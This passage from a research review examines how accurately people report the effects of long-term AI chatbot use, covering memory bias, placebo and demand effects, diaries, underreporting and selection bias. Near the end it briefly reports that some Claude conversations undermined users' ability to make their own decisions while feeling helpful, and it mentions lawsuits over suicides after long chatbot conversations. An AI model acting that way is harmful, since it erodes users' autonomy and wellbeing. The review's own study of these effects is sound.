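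That comparison didn't require anyone to judge AI's effect, but people in the first experiment also guessed what they would have scored without AI. Their average guess was 11.6, which means they believed AI had raised their scores by 4.9 points. Measured against the earlier study's participants, the gain was about 3.5 points. This second comparison is loose because it involves different people, but it suggests that users were right that AI helped and somewhat overestimated how much, whereas the METR programmers were wrong about whether it helped.

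People may have guessed high partly because they had little evidence of how well they were doing. According to HIIT, most users sent ChatGPT no more than one prompt per question, and they often pasted the question in and accepted the answer. In the first experiment, people's confidence in their answers averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Those who claimed more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on these experiments, argues that people can no longer judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce, because a beginner's work with AI can look like an expert's.

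People don't always overestimate their scores, though. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and every group guessed too low on average. The group without AI underestimated by 0.9 of a question, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5. Differences of that size between the groups could easily be due to chance. This isn't a direct replication of Fernandes and colleagues' work, because the test was different, but the result is consistent with their second experiment, in which having AI made little difference to how well people guessed their scores.

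### When people judge correctly

People judge their own performance more accurately when they find out promptly that they are wrong. Klopukh's University of Maryland master's thesis, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, compared ways of studying a text. Students who used ChatGPT study guides with blanks to fill in were less overconfident, and judged their own understanding more accurately, than those who reread the text or used guides without blanks. A student who can't fill in a blank learns at once that she doesn't know the answer, but she gets no such warning from reading a well-written explanation. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites older psychological experiments in which people were overconfident about material they found easy to process. A user who has spent a year reading clear answers from a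 chatbot may therefore overestimate how much she has learned.

Familiarity also helps people judge, but only the things they are familiar with. The METR programmers had years of experience with how long their repairs took, and they forecast those times fairly well, but they had no comparable experience of doing the same repair both with and without AI. Their knowledge of the code didn't make up for this, and there were signs that AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they knew best. Skill in a task may also make people better judges of their own performance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a well-known experiment in which people overestimated their skill less after being trained in it. If so, a user who hands a task to AI before learning to do it will have trouble judging either the result or her own ability.

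To judge AI's effect correctly, people also need to see the whole outcome, including the effect on their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs and the number of failures all grew several times faster. A developer who says that AI has increased his output may be right, but he may not know how much more time his colleagues spend reviewing his code.

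People's broad ratings of their own ability are a poor guide to how well they use AI or perform with it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students' ratings of their skill with AI, and of how well they monitored their thinking, predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot nor how well they did on a science task.

A long-term user may therefore judge some of AI's effects more reliably than others. For example, a translator who has timed her work for years and is paid by the page would see in her invoices if AI had doubled her output. She would have much less evidence about whether she still translates as well without AI as she used to, because she may not have translated a page alone for months.

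## How well do people remember their AI use and what they were like before it?

Someone who says that a year of heavy AI use has dulled her mind is relying on her memory of both how much she used AI and what she was like before. Researchers can compare the use she reports with computer records, but they can seldom verify what she was like before.

### How much people use AI

Most of the evidence on how well people remember their technology use comes from technologies older than AI. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that had both self-reports and logs of people's digital media use. Nearly all of the 66 comparisons concerned phones or social media. The correlation between reported and logged use was only 0.38, so reported use accounted for about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use.

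Scores on questionnaires about problematic or excessive use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. Parry and colleagues think these questionnaires measure something other than the amount of use. A user who says she is hooked on a chatbot may therefore be describing how worried she is. Her worry could matter more than the hours she spends, but it is poor evidence of how many there are.

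Averaging many people's estimates does not remove the error. In 49 comparisons of a group's average estimate with its average logged use, only three came within 5 per cent of the logs. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so researchers can't correct the estimates by adding or subtracting a standard amount. People may find use hard to estimate because it is frequent, often brief and mixed with other activities, as chatbot use is too.

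Random errors would mostly make real links between technology use and wellbeing look weaker than they are. But Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors depended on their wellbeing, and such errors can create a link where none exists. Suppose two people each spend an hour a day with a chatbot, and the unhappier one remembers it as two hours. A survey would link heavier use to unhappiness, although both used it equally. Logs can also be wrong, for example when tracking software counts an app that is only running in the background.

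A few researchers have checked people's reports of their AI use against records of it. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025), a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a study by Emily McKinley and colleagues, who collected up to 90 days of web browsing records from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites made up about 1 per cent of the students' website visits and 0.44 per cent of the public's. The researchers also asked the members of the public how often they used AI, and the answers correlated only moderately with their browsing.

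Some of that mismatch may come from the browsing records. They covered only Chrome and left out phone apps, so someone who mostly talks to ChatGPT on her phone could answer correctly and still seem to exaggerate. They also counted visits, and a visit can last a minute or an hour.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found a more encouraging result. Voncken collected 93 survey answers and 24 donated chat histories, then compared the histories with the answers of 24 survey respondents. The two groups matched closely on sessions per day and minutes per session, and the survey group reported only about two and a half more sessions a week than the histories showed.

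The groups differed much more in how they used ChatGPT. A short paragraph was 54 percentage points more common as the usual prompt in the survey, while a single short sentence was 42 points more common in the logs. The typical respondent named two kinds of task, but the typical log contained four, and coding and translation were each around 40 points more common in the logs. Voncken suggests that people remember their long, carefully written prompts and forget the quick questions in between. That is plausible, but respondents were asked about their usual habits, whereas the log analysis included any kind of task that made up at least a tenth of a person's prompts, so people could have left out an occasional task without forgetting it.

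The match on amount is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Voncken, to protect privacy, never linked people's answers to their own logs. If half the respondents reported double their true use and the other half reported far too little, the two groups could still look alike. With only 24 people in each group, the study could also have missed a sizeable difference. So the thesis gives little reason to think that people remember their chatbot use better than the phone users in Parry and colleagues' review remembered theirs.

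*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people's accounts of their chatbot use with their chat logs. The study asked 52 regular users to rank eight ways they used chatbots for personal questions, such as having the chatbot make a decision or lay out the options. A language model then sorted each person's messages into the same categories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use, while random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants were especially likely to overlook how often they asked the chatbot to judge or decide for them. Some may have understood the categories differently from how the model applied them, although nearly all accepted its analysis when shown it.

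In the same logs, the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year, which also makes a year of AI use hard to remember correctly. A user who answers "about ten times a day" may be describing last week accurately, but if her use has grown at that rate, the answer is far too high for last winter. She may then blame a change in herself on a habit she had barely formed when the change began.

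### Remembering an earlier self

In 1984, the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross published an experiment using an ineffective study-skills course. Students who wanted to take the course first rated their skills. Conway and Ross then randomly assigned them to take it or join a waiting list. Afterwards, the students rated their skills again and tried to recall their original ratings as accurately as they could.

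Students who had taken the course remembered their earlier ratings as lower than they were, while students on the waiting list made no such consistent error. The course had not raised anyone's grades, but the students who took it thought they had improved, largely because they remembered their past as worse than it was. Months later, they also remembered their grades for that term as better than they had been.

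Ross later explained such errors with a general account of how people remember themselves. People start from what they are like now, which they know fairly well. Then they consider whether they are likely to have changed, and they use that theory to work out what they must have been like before. In its purest form, this would mean:

remembered past = present − expected change

If a user rates her writing at 60 now and believes that AI has lowered it by ten points, she will remember it as a 70. If she believes that AI has raised it by ten points, she will remember a 50. In both cases, she reports the change she expected, so her memory adds no evidence. Real people also remember some facts, such as a prize or a failed exam, so their beliefs about AI don't determine everything they remember. But there are few such facts about something as vague as depth of thought, so those beliefs have more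 influence on how people remember it.

On this account, people who expect no change will also misremember the past, as too much like the present. Isaac, who told Beacock and colleagues that he used AI often and had noticed no change in himself, may have been right. Or he may have assumed he hadn't changed and remembered himself accordingly. The two Axios writers, who gave opposite reports, could both have misremembered in this way too. Harder had read that chatbots reduce mental engagement, which could have made her old memory seem better than it was, while VandeHei's enthusiasm could have made his old writing seem worse.

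Conway and Ross's students had volunteered for a course and put work into it, so they had a reason to want to see a benefit. A casual chatbot user has less at stake, so her memory may be less biased. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with chatbots. They would ask people to rate their concentration, assign half of them to use a chatbot for some months, and then ask everyone to recall their original rating.

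### When the standard changes

Response shift can mislead even someone who remembers her past perfectly. A user who reads a chatbot's polished prose all day may start to judge her own drafts more strictly and rate them lower, even though they are as good as before.

One remedy is to ask people to rate their past again by their current standard, then compare that with their rating of the present. Psychologists call this a then-test or retrospective pretest. It should work because a person who has become stricter is equally strict in both ratings, so the change in standard doesn't affect the difference between them.

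The example of Marta, the invented analyst, shows what the method fixes and what it doesn't. Her concentration actually fell from 70 to 64, but her standard had become five points stricter, so she rated the 64 as a 59. Suppose she had also rated herself last year, correctly, at 70. If she now re-rates last year by her new standard and remembers it correctly, she gives it a 65. But she remembers last year as four points better than it was, so she gives it a 69.

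| Comparison | Last year | Today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Last year's rating and today's | 70 | 59 | −11 |
| Past rated again, accurate memory | 65 | 59 | −6 |
| Past rated again, memory four points too high | 69 | 59 | −10 |

If Marta remembered last year accurately, the method would give the true change. Because she misremembers it, the method removes the five-point error from her stricter standard but adds a four-point error from memory, so the result is only slightly more accurate than the original comparison. If she had remembered last year as eight points better than it was, she would have rated it 73 and reported a fall of 14, which is less accurate than the original comparison.

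The method can also hide the response shift it is meant to reveal. A researcher would normally estimate the shift by subtracting Marta's original rating from her new rating of the same year. If she remembered the year accurately, the result would be 65 − 70 = −5, and the researcher would correctly conclude that her standard had become five points stricter. With her actual memory, the result is 69 − 70 = −1, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that her standard had barely changed.

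When people rate their past lower the second time, as in Conway and Ross's study, they may have learned to judge themselves more strictly, or they may believe they have improved. We can't tell which from the two ratings alone. Questions about particular behaviour help because "How many pages did you read before you picked up your phone?" leaves less room for a changing standard than "How good was your concentration?" But the person still has to remember the answer unless she wrote it down at the time.

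### What a diary adds

A diary shortens the period people have to remember. Brody, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, texted students at two American campuses every three days for three weeks. Each time, the students reported how many minutes they had studied in the past 72 hours and how many of those they had spent using AI. They reported an average of about 186 minutes of study per entry, including 36 minutes (19 per cent) with AI.

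Three hours of study in three days seems very little for a medical student, so some may have answered for a single day. Asking about a short, recent period doesn't prevent that kind of misreading. The 19 per cent may still be about right, as long as each student used the same period for both answers. Brody and colleagues had no device records to check the minutes against.

Repeated entries also show how much a person's AI use varies. Just over half of the variation in the share of study time spent with AI was between entries by the same student, and the rest was between students. A student asked only once, at the end of term, would have to summarize her varying use in a single figure, and she might base it on the week before an exam. Brody and colleagues attribute the variation within students to changing demands such as exams and deadlines. Some of it must also come from careless estimates,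 because a student who guesses 20 minutes one day and 40 the next will appear to change her use even if it is constant.

Diaries also preserve the order of events, which was useful in *Learning by Chatting?*, the eight-day nutrition experiment that compared ChatGPT with Google Search. Before the experiment, the two groups did about equally well on a question that involved reading a nutrition label. Afterwards, 95 per cent of the Google group answered it correctly, compared with 57 per cent of the ChatGPT group. On the day they studied labels, some ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had not seen any real ones. They wrote this before the final test, so they can't have invented it to excuse a poor result.

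The diaries also revealed differences that the test could not have shown. People in the ChatGPT group mentioned checking information against another source in 3 of 98 entries, and the Google group did so in 27 of 140. The ChatGPT users began with a narrow, often personal question in about a third of their entries, compared with 4 per cent for the Google users. The ChatGPT users also came away with ready-made products such as meal plans and shopping lists far more often. People may have checked things without writing it down, but both groups had the same instructions, so forgetfulness alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

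The evidence that ChatGPT users learned less overall is much weaker. They averaged 11.6 on the final test, while the Google users averaged 12.9. The published p-value of 0.069 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. *Learning by Chatting?* concludes that the ChatGPT group had worse learning outcomes, but the gap is too uncertain to support that. The groups clearly differed on only two multiple-choice questions, including the label question. The researchers found these by testing each question separately, which makes a chance finding more likely.

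### What a diary costs

Even people who agree to record all their app use leave out much of it. In a six-week study of smartphone use, researchers compared participants' own records with automatic logs. Participants recorded at most 70 per cent of the times they used an app, and less than 40 per cent on some reporting schedules. They also overestimated how long they used the apps. They forgot to report without reminders, but found frequent reporting a burden.

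Keeping the records also changed how participants used their phones. A person who has to write an entry each time she opens a chatbot may open it less, or use it for things she is happy to write about. Her diary could then be accurate without showing how she normally uses it. Participants in the nutrition experiment had to spend at least ten minutes a day learning and were asked to spend at least 20 minutes writing about it. The writing may have helped them remember the material and led them to check more sources. Since both groups wrote, this doesn't explain the differences between them, but it means we can't be sure that either group learned the way people do when nobody asks them to reflect on it.

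Many participants also drop out. The nutrition experiment began with 40 people in each group, but only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished. Those who dropped out found it hard to write the entries, upload screenshots or keep going, and the researchers removed others whose entries were consistently poor. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but the groups that remained may not have been. For example, if the quickest learners in the ChatGPT group got bored and left, the final scores would make ChatGPT look worse than it was.

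Missing entries can mislead even when people stay in a study. Of the 1,332 medical students whom Brody and colleagues invited, 71 enrolled and only 32 completed all seven entries. Over the three weeks, students who questioned the AI and followed up on its answers reported 179 minutes of AI use, compared with 59 for those who took its answers more passively. But in a comparison of individual entries, the difference shrank to about 11 minutes and could have been due to chance. The active users may have had higher totals simply because they sent in more entries, since a skipped entry added no minutes.

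Diaries are also less useful when the same person judges both the supposed cause and the supposed effect on the same day. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* tracked design students' reported AI use and their confidence in their abilities over 14 teaching days. A student in a good mood might overstate both, which would make AI use and confidence appear to rise together. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence that AI improved the students' designs, since they collected no expert ratings. Among the medical students, 63 of the 64 who had used AI for studying agreed at the start that it was helping them learn, but Brody and colleagues did not test whether it was.

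A diary protects a rating from later revision. If Marta had written down a 70 last January, the entry would have stayed at 70 even if her theory about AI later led her to remember a 74. Her stricter standard would still have affected her newer ratings, so recording pages read or minutes spent on a task before stopping would have been better. She would also have had to start the diary before she began using the chatbot. Harder, the Axios reporter, started her notes too late for them to show what her memory was like before she used AI.

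## How do expectations shape what users feel and report?

Even a diary entry written the same day can mislead if the writer expected AI to change her or knew what the researcher hoped to read. Suppose a student tells an interviewer that using a chatbot for a term has made her a more confident writer, and that she uses it only to check her grammar. She may say she is more confident because the interviewer seems to hope for that answer (a demand effect). Or she may really feel more confident, but only because she believed the chatbot would help (an expectation effect). She may also say she uses it only for grammar because she is ashamed that it drafted two of her essays (social desirability bias).

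Demand and shame change what she says, but expectation changes how she feels, and perhaps how well she writes, so she can be accurate when she reports feeling more confident. Holland defines an effect relative to an alternative, so her extra confidence is an effect of the chatbot when compared with having no chatbot, but not when compared with having a fake one that she believed in just as much.

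### Saying what the listener wants to hear

In the classic account of demand effects, *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne describes asking a few acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in a short experiment asked "Where?" when given the same request.

Orne's team then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it. They gave each person some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet, took away the person's watch and left. People were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In a second version, written instructions on a card were to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. People still went on for hours, and said afterwards that it must have been an endurance test.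 These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they illustrate volunteers' willingness to comply but don't measure it.

Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, and that they work out what it is supposed to show and help to show it, mostly without realising. The clues include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment knows that the researchers expect a change, and a survey given before and after a year of AI use provides the same clue. But Orne suspected that very obvious clues backfire, because people who notice what the researcher wants may try especially hard to be honest.

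More recent researchers have measured demand effects by telling participants the purpose of a study instead of hiding it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019), about 19,000 people did 11 standard economic tasks online, such as sharing money with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they were expected to give or work more than usual, and told others that they were expected to give or work less. If the clues in an ordinary study are weaker than these announcements, people's undistorted behaviour should lie between that of the two groups. The groups differed by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations, or about two points on an IQ scale. When the researchers instead told participants that they would be doing them a favour by giving or working more, or less, the difference rose to 0.6 standard deviations, or about nine IQ points.

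Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. On average, this did not detectably change the results, even when respondents could earn money by confirming the hypothesis. Gaurav Sood, quoted in the blog post *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), gives the less reassuring explanation that many respondents didn't notice the hypothesis and so couldn't go along with it. Telling people the hypothesis raised the share who could identify it by 25 percentage points at most, and often by less than ten.

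Expectations can also have large effects in particular studies even when the average effect is small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that had told people what to expect. The average shift towards the hypothesis was about 0.2 standard deviations, but results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a shift of 0.9 standard deviations towards it or nearly 0.5 away from it. In economics, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that the likely impact of such effects is limited and that good design normally deals with them.

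That conclusion applies much better to online surveys and economic tasks than to interviews. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, which online surveys remove. In 450 interviews in Bangalore, where such cues were present, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012, *"Yours is better!"*) found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a piece of technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, although the alternative was identical. When the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. People favoured the interviewer's version even when the researchers had made it obviously worse.

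Many first-person reports about AI come from conversations more like Dell's than like an anonymous survey. Beacock and colleagues' participants were talking to researchers who wanted to hear about their experiences with AI. A participant who describes a transformation gets more interested follow-up questions than one who says that little has changed. In a support group for people harmed by chatbots, a new member may hear several accounts before giving her own, and may notice that stories like those get the warmest response. She may also admit things there that she would hide from a researcher. These pressures are plausible, but the evidence for them in reports about AI is indirect. Praising a stranger's gadget is much easier than inventing a year of one's life, so we can't use Dell's figures to estimate how strong they are.

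### Feeling what one expects to feel

Demand can't explain everything people report after taking a placebo, because some of them are astonished to learn what they took. The clearest evidence comes from microdosing, which means regularly taking a tenth to a fifth of a normal dose of a psychedelic such as LSD. People who microdose often say it makes them happier and more creative, and their testimonials closely resemble those of chatbot enthusiasts.

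For *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (2021), Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues recruited people who already planned to microdose with their own drugs. Following online instructions, participants filled opaque capsules with either a microdose or nothing, sorted them into weekly envelopes with a printed code, shuffled the envelopes and drew four. The researchers could tell from the codes what each capsule contained, but the participants couldn't. Over four weeks, one group took only empty capsules, another took microdoses in two of the weeks, and the third took them in all four. Of the 240 people who started, 191 finished.

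The group that microdosed for all four weeks improved in wellbeing, mindfulness and satisfaction with life, and became less paranoid. If they had written testimonials, these would have been favourable and sincere. But the group that took empty capsules also became more mindful and less paranoid, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. People reported slightly better mood, energy and creativity on days when they took a microdose, but these differences disappeared once Szigeti and colleagues accounted for what people thought they had taken. In 21 of 22 comparisons between people whose capsules had the same contents, those who guessed "microdose" gave significantly better reports than those who guessed "placebo". One participant noticed more vivid colours during the trial, and could hardly believe it when he counted his leftover doses and found that he had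 taken no microdoses.

Szigeti and colleagues attribute the benefits to the placebo effect, which is probably partly right. The trial had no group that took no capsules, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Participants also guessed what they had taken after rating their mood, so someone having a good day could have concluded that she had taken the drug. In a later survey, 86 per cent said they had been wondering about the capsule before anyone asked, but they could have been using their mood as a clue all day. The trial doesn't rule out a small effect of the drug itself, but it does show that people who carefully observe themselves for weeks while taking an inactive substance can produce the kind of report that users offer as proof that the drug works.

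Expectation may also affect test scores. For a brain-training study published in 2016, Cyrus Foroughi and his colleagues put up two flyers at George Mason University. One advertised "brain training & cognitive enhancement", while the other mentioned only research credits. The team kept the training session to one hour so that the training itself would not affect the results, according to George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*. Students who answered the first flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while those who answered the second did not improve, according to the abstract quoted in *Placebo effects in brain training* (2016).

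The students chose which flyer to answer, however, so the groups may have differed from the start. People attracted by cognitive enhancement may have tried harder on the second test. A follow-up study, *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, examined whether people believe that intelligence can change and found that this belief did not contribute to placebo effects, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Long-term AI users also chose to use AI, many of them because they expected it to make them more capable.

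### An AI that wasn't there

Several experiments have tested expectations about AI by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was none. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people unscrambled words. In the second, which analysed data from 75 people, everyone solved one set of 40 puzzles without help and another after being told that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. Nothing adjusted the puzzles in either set.

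| Puzzles out of 40 | Expected to solve | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly with AI | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Without AI | 21.1 | 24.3 |

People expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI than without it, but solved about the same number either way. They predicted their score with the AI almost exactly but underestimated how well they would do alone. After doing both sets, they were less positive about their performance in general but still rated it higher with the AI. A user who says "I could never have done this alone" may also be underestimating what they can do without AI.

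Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, with 255 people in three groups, had more mixed results. The webcam story did not reliably raise people's expectations. A simpler story, in which the program made puzzles easier after errors, did raise them, and that group also rated its performance higher afterwards. Neither story changed how many puzzles people solved. But people in the webcam group were more inclined than those without an assistant to say that the puzzles had adapted to their stress, even though no adaptive system existed.

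Within both experiments, people who expected more from the webcam AI tended to do better with it. Strong expectations may have improved their performance, but Kosch and colleagues controlled only the stories, not how much each person believed them, and confident people may differ in other ways. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) offers some further support. People had to tell letters apart, supposedly with an AI that would either help or hinder them. They expected to do well whichever description they had heard. They also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, apparently because they took in information faster, but the improvement was too uncertain to be established. A repeat of the study confirmed that a negative description didn't lower expectations.

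Expecting harm can also affect how people judge their own performance, at least when conditioning reinforces what they are told. In *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals*, Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues (2018) gave 80 people fake brain stimulation during a learning task. They told participants what effect to expect and used conditioning, which teaches people to associate a treatment with a result. Participants led to expect harm predicted that they would perform worse and felt that they had, which is called a nocebo effect. A user who believes that chatbots dull the mind could therefore feel duller for that reason alone, but none of these experiments tested chatbot use, short-term or long-term.

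Researchers can't easily solve this problem by blinding users, that is, by hiding from them whether they are using AI. An opaque capsule hides its contents, and the fake AI in the puzzle experiments supposedly worked out of sight, but chatbot users see what the chatbot writes. Someone who asks for a draft and gets nothing knows that she is in the comparison group, and someone who gets a useless draft will soon suspect it. Researchers can conceal which model people are using, or whether it has been set to be more agreeable, but not whether they are using one at all. Blinding often fails even with pills. According to *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, researchers report checking whether blinding worked in only 2 to 7 per cent of pain and psychiatric trials, and in about half of the trials where they checked, it hadn't.

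Measuring performance instead of asking about it reduces the influence of expectations but doesn't eliminate it. In the microdosing trial, neither the drug nor people's guesses about it affected their scores on mental tests, and the imaginary AI didn't help people solve puzzles. But the brain-training students' scores did rise. Belief seems to affect what people say about their abilities more reliably than it affects the abilities.

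### Hiding what is embarrassing

Users may also underreport how much they use AI and what they use it for. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, note that survey estimates of how many people use AI can differ by up to 40 percentage points in the same setting. To find out why, they asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and other students'. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90 per cent. The students are one another's peers, so the two figures should match if they all answered honestly and judged one another correctly.

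Ling and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to shame. In a second survey, they asked 98 undergraduates to explain it, and many said that admitting to AI use meant admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work. But these students were explaining other people's answers, so they may only have been guessing at plausible reasons, like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects. One student gave the opposite explanation, that a small number of heavy users made everybody think AI was everywhere. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, compares this to how students often overestimate their peers' drinking.

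The wording of the question could also matter. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 per cent of the students believed that *the average student* used AI. If 60 of every 100 students on a campus used it and everyone knew this, all 100 could truthfully say that the average student did. That would produce a 40-point gap without anyone hiding or misjudging anything. The University of Chicago describes the question differently, as asking how frequently peers use AI, but that could cause the same problem if the researchers counted every answer above "never" as use. So we can only guess how much of the survey's 30-point gap comes from shame. Comparing each student's answer with a record of her own use would be a better test.

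Shame about using AI also depends on the audience. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that employees might exaggerate their use where employers want them to adopt AI. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, used other students as interviewers because its authors expected people to be more guarded with staff. It also avoided direct questions about shame or guilt. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who feel dependent on chatbots, collected testimonials through an anonymous questionnaire. Anonymity may not be enough, though, because the Chicago survey was anonymous too. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that other common remedies can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

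An embarrassing admission therefore deserves some extra trust. The academic in Aal and colleagues' paper who said she let ChatGPT draft her response to three talks had good reason to keep quiet about it, so she probably did it. But being embarrassed doesn't make people better at judging cause and effect.

### Borrowed words and causes

Orne counted rumours among the clues people use to infer what a study should find. AI users now get such clues from the news, even if they never take part in a study. "Cognitive debt", which an MIT experiment on essay writing popularised, and "AI psychosis" each combine a symptom with a cause. Someone who has felt vaguely slow for months can pick up the phrase "cognitive debt" and come to believe that AI is responsible. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* acknowledges that public language about dependence may influence how people answer questions about it.

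Expectations may also have shaped reports of microdosing. Most of the people interviewed for *Experiences of microdosing psychedelics in an attempt to support wellbeing* had researched it first, some of them in a popular book or on Reddit, and one said that reading other users' reports had helped him. If later users learn from earlier ones what to look for, a hundred similar testimonials are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

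A new phrase can also help people recognise something real. A man who spent weeks convinced by a chatbot that he had made a great discovery may not have known how to describe this, or may have been too ashamed to try, until he read about somebody else. When reports multiply after a burst of publicity, the cause may be more harm, more recognition of old harm, or more people fitting ordinary troubles to a well-known story. Dates can sometimes separate these possibilities, because a worried message sent to a friend before the phrase was in use can't have borrowed it. An experiment could go further by giving an article about cognitive debt to a random half of a group of users, then asking everyone to rate their concentration. Turi's results suggest that the article might lower the ratings, but negative descriptions failed in the letter experiment, which suggests that the article might have little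 effect.

Sometimes users borrow an explanation from the chatbot itself. *Through the AI Thinking Space* (Jeremiah, 2024), an autoethnography by an academic in New Zealand, describes two months of daily ChatGPT use that ended in frustration. Jeremiah asked ChatGPT to analyse their conversations for whatever was holding back her thinking. It described her as curious and goal-oriented but impatient. When she objected that she had been patient and polite, and asked for proof, it quoted lines she had typed, including "it's been a waste of time with you". She came to accept the description, and credits the chatbot with "complete impartiality".

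The quotations are good evidence that Jeremiah was sometimes impatient, which she had not noticed or had forgotten. Her other evidence is weaker. She then used three customised versions of ChatGPT for another two months and passed each one's analysis to the others. They largely agreed, but they had been given one another's conclusions and presumably ran on the same underlying model. One wrote that another "is correct". When she gave them ten of her emails to check whether she was like this with people too, the analysis she quotes again compared the emails with the earlier findings. She concludes that her drive to achieve had caused her creative stagnation, although she had no measure of her creativity and did not compare her messages with anyone else's.

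Her paper doesn't show how much of this self-description she would have reached without ChatGPT. "Goal-oriented", "high expectations" and "impatient for results" would fit many academics. She could have tested the description by removing the names from her emails and those of nine colleagues, then asking a fresh chatbot to pick out hers using only the description.

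## Whose experiences get reported?

Harder, VandeHei and Jeremiah all publish as part of their jobs, so their experiences with AI reached print, but most people's never do. An experience has to pass several filters before the public hears of it, and people whose experiences are reported may differ systematically from those whose aren't. This is selection bias, and it can make a collection of reports misleading even if every report in it is accurate.

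### From an experience to a published report

The first filter is continued use, since someone who gives up on a chatbot after two weeks can't report its long-term effects. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot that helps 500 of them and hinders the other 500. A year later, 400 of those it helped still use it, but only 100 of those it hindered. If a researcher interviews the remaining 500, 80 per cent will truthfully say that it helps them. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that people who had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, even on similar tasks. They may have learned to use it better, but the gap would also appear if nobody had learned anything and the unsuccessful users had left.

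Reports from long-term users can also make AI look worse than it is. If some people become dependent and keep using AI while casual users stop, dependent users will make up a larger share of long-term users than of everyone who started.

The user then has to notice a change. The changes people miss are mostly slow harms and harms that feel like help. According to The Decoder's account of an analysis of 1.5 million chats, conversations with Claude in rare cases undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't solve this problem, because people can't report a harm they never recognise.

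People's worries are a poor guide to who relies on AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, and 56 per cent were at least somewhat worried about AI leaving people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of this group said that losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of the unworried group. By these rounded figures, 11 per cent of Americans were worried and expected significant disruption, while another 15 per cent expected it without being worried. A study that recruited only people worried about dependence would therefore miss more than half of those who expected significant disruption. Such disruption isn't necessarily a sign of harm, since losing a car is disruptive too.

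Someone who notices a change will find it easier to blame AI if they know a phrase such as "cognitive debt". Someone who doesn't may attribute a real effect of AI to age. Reports will therefore tend to overstate effects that have a popular name and miss effects that don't.

Many people who credit or blame AI keep it to themselves. Of the 1,000 professionals from the general workforce whom a version of Claude interviewed for Anthropic (2025), 69 per cent mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker told no one about it "because I know how a lot of people feel about AI". Users of companion chatbots also describe stigma in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025). Stigma can hide benefits as well as harms, because a man who is happier since he began talking to an AI girlfriend may not want to say so. Executives who have staked their companies on AI, however, have an incentive to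 publicise its benefits.

The people worst affected may be unable to report their experiences. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes wrongful-death lawsuits against chatbot companies over people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In these cases, relatives have to reconstruct what happened, partly from what the person left behind.

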